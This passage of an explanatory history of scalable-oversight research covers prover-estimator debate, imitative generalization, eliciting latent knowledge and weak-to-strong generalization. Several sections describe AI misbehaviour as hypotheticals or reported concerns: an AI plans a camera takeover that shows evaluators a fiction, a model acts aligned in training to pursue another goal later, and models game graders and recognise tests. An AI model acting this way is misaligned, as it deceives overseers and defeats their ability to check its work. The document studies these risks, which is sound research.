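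4. The prover chooses a subclaim and the process repeats. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. If one of 100 steps is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each step a 1% chance of being false and still say that the conclusion is wrong. The prover can't exploit this, because the estimate for any step it picks will probably be off by only one percentage point.

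Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum average score whatever the estimator does. They also proved that for any dishonest prover there is an estimator, using not much more computation than the prover, that holds the prover's average score close to zero if its answers are usually wrong. Training that finds the best strategies should therefore produce a prover that answers almost all questions correctly. The guarantee is about averages, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it builds one by a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure on a hard problem, so real training would have to find the estimator another way.

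The guarantee for honest provers mainly requires that the prover know the answers to all its subclaims and that its argument be stable. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the main answer changes must be at most ρ·ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion needs every one of 100 steps, ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be false. The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined as authors.

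In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving agreed. Barnes's original concern was how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. The new protocol is safe because it rejects both when they are unstable, and she wrote that it does not solve her original examples. She also objected that it excludes arguments in which every step must be correct. The corrected definition does not exclude them outright, but the protocol would handle them no better than checking steps at random. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds, and for these arguments ρ^d is about the number of steps in the whole tree.

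Other commenters asked what happens if the prover detects a flaw that the estimator can't, or if people make systematic errors. Irving answered that the two AIs must have similar abilities and knowledge, and called systematic human error "a big issue". Experiments are needed to find out how often honest arguments on real questions are stable.

### Judging one step at a time

Prover-estimator debate ends with a person judging one small claim. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge arguments in such small pieces. Ought wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The work involved no machine learning. When Owain Evans announced the results, he wrote that the purpose was to learn whether amplification, debate and similar methods were viable.

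Participants at depth 0, the baseline, did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Evaluations that used one or two levels of the argument did better across a range of settings, because people noticed implausible steps in some of the arguments for false claims. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and warned of limitations in the method. The result is modestly encouraging, but the arguments were short, and beating chance falls far short of the reliability a training signal needs.

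The forum question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* says that Ought's later attempts failed, which made many people pessimistic about factored cognition, the idea that people can solve complex problems in pieces when each person sees very little of the whole. It questions whether the failure counts against amplification, because Ought focused on subproblems that people could finish quickly, which amplification doesn't require. The distinction is fair, since H sees the whole question in the 2018 proposal and can adjust to each answer. Poor results from isolated participants count against a strict version in which nobody has much time or context, but they would count against amplification in general only if more time and context failed to help.

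### Inaccessible information

Debate and amplification are both meant to justify an answer by reasoning through it in steps. Barnes and Christiano noted that a model can also learn things from patterns in data. A debater might say that a physics problem is easier to solve by considering energy than forces, only because that approach has worked before. To defend this claim in a debate, it would have to go back through all the problems it had seen.

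Christiano made a more general argument against amplification from this, in an essay of 2021, *My research methodology*. He calls something a model has learned inaccessible if people can neither check it directly nor rely on the model to report it correctly after training on things they can check. In his example, an AI learns physics from video, and splitting questions into parts doesn't bring out what it knows:

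1. The AI watches a great many videos and searches through possible models of the physical world for one that predicts them well. The model it finds may mix detailed physics with more abstract concepts.
2. The same model predicts things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. These predictions are valuable, and nothing else can replace them.
3. The search took far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question, and it produced too many intermediate results to remember. H therefore can't divide the search into parts and give them to copies of X, and a debater can't retrace it either.
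4. If people refuse to use the model because they can't check it, they fall behind competitors who do use it.
5. If they do use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras and show a convincing fiction. People who judge the plan by its predicted video would rate it highly.

Even with amplification, H can't find out what is happening off camera, so H can't tell this plan from a good one. Asking the AI and rewarding good answers isn't enough, because people who don't know the truth can only reward answers that sound plausible.

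The argument depends most on its third premise, because amplification could still work if a trained model could explain the evidence for its beliefs in manageable pieces. The premise is believable, since large neural networks learn from far more data than they can recall, but the essay reports no experiment showing that the missing knowledge would matter as the argument requires. Christiano was deliberately working on the worst case, so he rejected any method for which he could tell a plausible story of serious failure, even if he didn't know how likely that failure was. By that standard, the argument rules out amplification as a complete solution, but it doesn't establish how well the method would work on a particular model.

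### Imitative generalization

Christiano's proposed repair was imitative generalization. The AI still searches for a way to predict the data, but only among descriptions of the world that people can understand, if necessary with help from amplification or debate. A good description, z, has a high value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(dataᵢ | z)

where P(z) is how plausible people find the description before they see the data, and the sum measures how well people who use it can predict each piece of data. An ordinary neural network also fits its data, but no person has judged whether the patterns it uses make sense.

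Barnes explained imitative generalization to Filan using an example about labeling photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in the training photographs stands on snow. A network might learn that snow means husky, and then fail on a husky standing on grass. In imitative generalization, the AI instead looks for written instructions that help people label the photographs. "Snow means husky" and "a husky is grey, fluffy and wolf-like" fit the training photographs equally well, but people who know roughly what dogs are will find the description of the animal more plausible. They then use the chosen instructions to label new photographs, and a model learns from their labels.

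For the AI that learned physics, the hope was that people could use such a description to predict the video and to work out whether someone had hacked the camera. Barnes said in 2021 that nobody yet had a version that seemed likely to work. The description would have to be as easy for a computer to improve as a neural network, but still understandable to people.

Christiano then found a way the repair could fail. The best description of the world might be entirely about atoms, and might predict the video by reading the recorded data straight from the atoms of the simulated computer. People could use it to predict every frame without learning which atoms make up a person or a hacked camera. Adding those facts would make the description longer and so less plausible in advance, lowering log P(z), without improving its predictions. The search would therefore leave them out, even though people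 need them.

As told, the story is impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But Christiano concluded in *My research methodology* that the difficulty remains in less extreme cases. An AI has to reason about some things in broad terms, but its concepts could still be more detailed than human ones, or alien to people. He thought this version could probably happen, and went back to looking for a way to improve or replace imitative generalization, which led to his later work on eliciting latent knowledge.

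## Why the work faded and how its authors judged it

Christiano published *My research methodology* in March 2021, shortly after leaving OpenAI. By then all three people who wrote the 2018 paper on debate had left the company, including two who had also helped write the amplification paper.

### Who left, and when

Geoffrey Irving left first, which put Christiano in charge of the alignment team. In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving to start a new project with several colleagues. More people followed over the next two months, and most of the group went on to work at Anthropic, the company that grew out of the project. Christiano announced in early 2021 that he was leaving too, and Jan Leike joined OpenAI to lead the alignment team. On 27 April, Christiano wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was now working full-time on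 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new non-profit.

The book paper, whose authors included Christiano and Leike, appeared in September 2021, so OpenAI was still publishing work on a simplified form of amplification months after Christiano had gone. Nobody at the company seems to have announced a decision to stop. The people who had proposed the method left, and the remaining team moved on to other experiments.

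### Christiano's reasons for leaving

Christiano wrote in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that began on 30 April 2021, that he left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on more theoretical questions. He had always expected to return to them and did not think OpenAI was the best place to do so. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the team.

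Christiano had stayed so long because he wanted OpenAI to have a strong team applying the best available alignment methods to its most advanced models. He thought there was a reasonable chance that AI developers would fail at alignment just by doing the work badly when it mattered most, and that experienced teams were the best protection against this. The team still existed under Leike, and Christiano, now outside OpenAI, was tentatively enthusiastic about its work.

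Many of the people he used to talk to had also left, so he had less to gain by staying and more reason to talk to people elsewhere. The departures had already shaken up OpenAI's safety work, and it felt like a good time to change his team's management too, though he admitted that "this might have been a rationalization".

The role of technical doubts is harder to judge. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano why he had moved on from amplification in 2021 when people had raised similar objections years earlier. One of the earlier objections concerned translation by people who know only one of the two languages. A model can learn to translate by reading enormous amounts of text, but a person who has read none of it can't find subquestions that make up for that lack of experience.

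Christiano remembered discussing this example at a workshop in about 2016. At the time, he hoped that amplification could do the learning itself, with copies of the model studying different parts of the data. Until mid-2017 he thought something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed "more fundamental extra ingredients", and he began discussing the problem with colleagues at OpenAI, mainly Irving. The amplification paper came out that October.

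Christiano told Shah that his return to theory was "definitely not" because he had come to believe the algorithms weren't ready. He had already worked at OpenAI for about three years with these doubts, which supports his account. The doubts still influenced what he did next, since much of his later theoretical work tried to repair the weaknesses he had found in amplification.

All this is one person's account, written in 2021, of opinions he held as much as five years earlier. He was also writing publicly about a former employer and was reluctant to speak for the others who had left. His account explains his own choices fairly well, and the 50% chance of success he gave the basic strategy in 2017 fits what he told Shah. But it reveals little about why OpenAI didn't ask other people to continue the work.

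Irving knew about the same problems but worried less than Christiano. Christiano said this was because he wanted an algorithm with no plausible way to fail, while Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. Irving has kept working on debate, including the 2025 prover-estimator version.

### Weak results and simpler methods

Christiano didn't give disappointing experiments as a reason for leaving. The experiments on toy problems had gone well. OpenAI published the more discouraging results on books only after he had left, although as an author he may have known about them earlier.

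Simpler methods are a more likely part of the explanation, above all reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI had used this method, which trains models on human comparisons, to summarize Reddit posts. When asked which work he was proudest of, Christiano gave two candidates. One was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it, and the other was the line of theory that led to iterated amplification and then to "a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification".

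Christiano also considered which safety research had reduced the risk from AI, by imagining that a sudden jump in computing power had made AI dangerous overnight. He thought developers would use something like RLHF with the best evaluations they could find, and that the discussion of debate and amplification would help moderately by making developers better at using models in those evaluations. In this scenario, RLHF is the main technique, and amplification improves the feedback it uses.

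There was also little immediate need for anything more elaborate than ordinary human feedback. In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that people hired to look at responses from ChatGPT or Claude could usually tell whether the responses were good. Amplification was designed for tasks where people can't tell. As long as most commercial uses of AI were easier than that, a company could keep improving its models with ordinary feedback. Nobody from OpenAI has given this as the reason the work faded, but it would explain how a method could lose support without an experiment refuting it.

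### Eliciting latent knowledge

At ARC, Christiano stopped running experiments. He told Filan in 2021 that he had spent years mostly writing code, and said of his current work, "I just stare at whiteboards". He was still looking for an algorithm that would meet his worst-case standard.

In *My research methodology*, he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding such an algorithm. He wrote in the question-and-answer session that most of his colleagues thought success unlikely but were glad for him to try. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted both kinds of research to continue.

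ARC's main research problem became known as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Suppose a model predicts what a camera will show, but represents the world in concepts very different from human ones. People could use labelled examples to train it to say whether there is a cat in the room, but it might instead learn to predict whether a person looking at the picture would say there was a cat, which gives the right answer only until someone tampers with the camera.

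Christiano described several attempts to make the model learn the right answer:

1. Researchers could prefer a translation from the model's concepts to human ones that is simple or quick to compute. Christiano thought this was not enough.
2. They could check whether the answers fit together. If the model reports barking, for example, it should usually report a dog as well. But a model that predicts human opinions could pass this test too, because people also expect barking to come from dogs.
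3. They could examine why the answers fit together, and prefer a model in which the reason is simple. In the extreme case, a single connection in the network would link barking to dogs.

None of these quite worked, he said, and the research was still looking for a combination that would handle all the difficult cases.

The project kept amplification's aim of letting people judge a plan with the help of everything the AI knows, but dropped the assumption that people could reach this knowledge by breaking questions into simpler ones. As Christiano pointed out to Filan, "What is the height of the Eiffel Tower?" doesn't break down that way, and someone has to go and look to find the answer.

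Decomposition still had a place in Christiano's plans. If a model works out new facts from old ones in a long series of steps, a person who has seen the results of the first n − 1 steps can judge step n more easily. He said this led back to amplification and debate. But the facts at the start of the series would have to come from somewhere else.

### OpenAI's work under Leike

At DeepMind, Leike had already developed recursive reward modelling, a method closely related to amplification. People train assistants on tasks they can judge, use those assistants to judge harder tasks, and train the next assistants on the results. The main difference from amplification is that people can evaluate an action after seeing its consequences, so a model may act on an intuition that nobody could have justified beforehand. Christiano thought this could allow more capable models, but he worried that a group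 of weaker models would have to control a stronger one, and that a failure could be catastrophic.

In his talk, given after he left OpenAI, Leike described several of the company's later experiments. In one, a model learned to criticise code. Human trainers put bugs into ChatGPT's answers and recorded them, and the critic then learned through RLHF to find such flaws. It missed far fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, an improvement Leike estimated was equivalent to using about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining. But the critic was tested on the same kind of artificial bug it was trained on.

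A harder test was whether the critic helped people decide if a program was correct without running it. The researchers knew the answer from automatic tests. People did better on average with the critic, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding maybe".

The critic relied on amplification's central idea that a model's help can improve human judgment. It did not use a tree of subquestions, because it only pointed out a flaw for a person to check. In principle, people could also use a critic to train a better critic, and Leike described this kind of repetition as a common theme of scalable oversight. The experiment tested only one step of this process.

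Another project used three models to train one to write easily checked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. An "honest prover" tried to write a correct solution that would convince a small verifier, a "sneaky prover" tried to write a wrong one that would convince it, and the verifier tried to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Unlike debaters, the provers never answered each other or switched roles.

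People then had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. As the training went on, their judgments became more accurate and took less time. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. But the more readable model solved far fewer problems than it might have. Leike thought it was a mistake to make the model reason and explain at the same time, and suggested letting it think privately first and then write a clear solution. This would resemble amplification less, since people would no longer see the work that led to the answer.

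### Weak-to-strong generalization

Amplification tries to give a strong model better labels than a person could produce alone. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) instead gave a strong model poor labels and measured how far it could outperform those labels. Leike and Jeff Wu, the first author of the book paper, also worked on the paper.

They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. After training it on correct answers, they had it label new examples, and a much larger model trained on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The result is the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the larger model recovers:

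PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the larger model scores 75%, PGR is 0.5.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about a quarter of the gap when its labels came from the smallest supervisor. When the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80%. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where a model has to predict which response people prefer, the larger model usually recovered only about 10%.

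Leike cared most about this task, and he took the result as some evidence that RLHF won't scale to models much more capable than people. But human supervisors differ from small models, and he called the comparison an argument by analogy.

Burns and colleagues kept one part of iterated amplification, the use of each model to help train a more capable one. They cited Christiano's work for this idea, which they called bootstrapping, and tested it on chess puzzles. A small model labelled positions for a slightly larger one, which did the same for the next. This worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. But they gave the supervisor no help at any stage and did not divide the task. The method relies on the stronger model already being able to do the task, so that weak labels only need to bring out this ability.

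The paper also briefly assesses the earlier research. It lists the 2018 amplification paper among work that confronted the central problem but was limited mainly to theory and toy problems. It puts the book paper among studies of people supervising existing models, which did not address the main difficulties of supervising superhuman ones. Both criticisms are fair, although having small models supervise large ones is also a substitute for the real problem.

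### Later judgments

In 2021, when a reader asked whether anyone was still pursuing amplification, Christiano called it "a plausible algorithm" for training superhuman systems, though one that nobody had fully worked out. He named two limits, inaccessible information and the problem behind obfuscated arguments, and he saw imitative generalization as a continuation of the same work.

In the question-and-answer session, a reader objected that H, the person in the combined system, has their own values and might sometimes use an answer to pursue them instead of the assigned task. The reader argued that a model trained to predict H could learn to do the same. Christiano replied that in practice H would be a monitored process with many contractors, who would discuss difficult cases and make few large value judgments. He was more concerned that a model's highly optimised answers might lead these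 people to behave badly.

At the end of 2022, Christiano still thought AI assistants could plausibly help people supervise other AIs, but he saw two ways this supervision could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or a model might behave well during training only because this served a different goal, which it would pursue later. Assistants were meant to improve the evaluations, and neither they nor amplification would by themselves prevent the second failure.

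In 2024, Leike wanted to combine methods instead of choosing one. His goal was an AI that could do alignment research, and he hoped that people could train it because judging such research is easier than producing it. AI assistance and weak-to-strong generalization might each help. The AI would only need to be slightly more capable than people and trustworthy enough for its work to be useful, and it could then help align its successors. This plan has the same structure as iterated amplification, with research replacing the question-answering step.

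Irving is still optimistic about the wider alignment problem. In August 2026, when he was chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream alignment research. Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions cannot align superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026).

Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said he had joined both the non-profit's and the company's boards, but according to the Foundation he is only a non-voting observer on the company's. The announcement credited his earlier work on RLHF and did not mention amplification.

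His public warnings that autumn were about AI training in general. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that both Christiano and the host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, warned about alignment and how quickly time is running out to make AI safe. Christiano worried that models are rewarded in training for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, also reported his concern that models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want.

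Iterated amplification was supposed to provide better grading, among other things. According to the host's summary of *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published that November, Christiano expects that better graders and fixes for models that game their rewards will help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and the remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves while progress is accelerating.
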